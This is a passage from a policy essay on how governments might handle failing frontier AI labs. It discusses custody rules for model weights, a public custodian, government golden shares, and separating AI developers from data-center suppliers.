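That wider rule could cover too many organizations. A hospital that runs a downloaded model should not have to write a framework for catastrophic risks, and it would be hard to define exactly how the hospital differs from a new owner. Sellers would also object, because bidders would pay less for a model that came with duties. But every bidder would face the same duties, so no buyer could win an auction by promising the least testing.

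### Custody of the weights

Separate rules could apply to the model weights rather than to the company. A law could require anyone holding frontier weights to keep a list of copies, meet a security standard, and report any theft, even if it hurt no one. It could also forbid transfers to holders that did not meet the standard and name a public custodian for weights with no capable owner.

Such a law would also help in bankruptcy court. Judges in *Midlantic* and the 23andMe case refused to let bankruptcy override state laws of this kind, but officials mostly have no such law for model weights.

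The custodian would need secure computers. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn data centers left idle by a crash into a public cloud. Part of that cloud could guard the weights, though that is not his purpose. The worry is how the government might use the models. A military that wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits might welcome a failed lab's weights. The law could separate the custodian from any agency that wanted to use the weights, and require the custodian to delete them once no court or investigator needed them.

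### The government as shareholder

Public shareholdings got more attention in 2026, after the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, but argues that if the government gives financial relief to any firm in a crash, the public should get something comparable in return, such as shares. He is mainly concerned with fairness to taxpayers, not model safety.

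Ordinary shares would do little for safety. When the US government acquired shares in Intel, it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters. A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, would be more useful. In 2025 the government obtained one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and the president can use this share to stop US Steel from moving its headquarters.

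A golden share in an AI lab could let a government veto the licensing of the lab's weights or the waiver of its claims against departing staff. Microsoft paid Inflection for both, so a government with that veto could have asked for testing before agreeing. Microsoft might then have hired the researchers one at a time instead.

Shares also give a government a reason to go easy on the lab. If it owns 10% of a lab, imposing a six-month delay that costs the owners $5.2 billion would cost the Treasury $520 million. Rival labs might reasonably suspect officials would be stricter with them, and private investors might assume the state would never let its own lab fail. That assumption would make it harder for officials to walk away from the next negotiation.

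### Taking away the rescuers

Ramzanali also proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", which would separate the companies that develop AI from those that run data centers. The name refers to the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. He wants Congress to restrict circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a lab that then spends the money on the supplier's products. His main aim is to stop trouble at one company from spreading to others.

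The two measures would also remove some of a distressed lab's most likely rescuers. If they eliminated the $7 billion private offer in the earlier example, the owners would accept conditions costing them up to $11 billion, rather than $5 billion. Under the outside-option principle, the likely settlement would rise only from $5 billion to $5.5 billion.

More labs would probably fail, though, since suppliers now provide much of their money. The government would have to fund more rescues itself or accept more closures. A lab might also turn to Gulf investors, some of whom are building their own data centers. Unless the rule covered foreign owners, a foreign state could take the place of Google or Microsoft.
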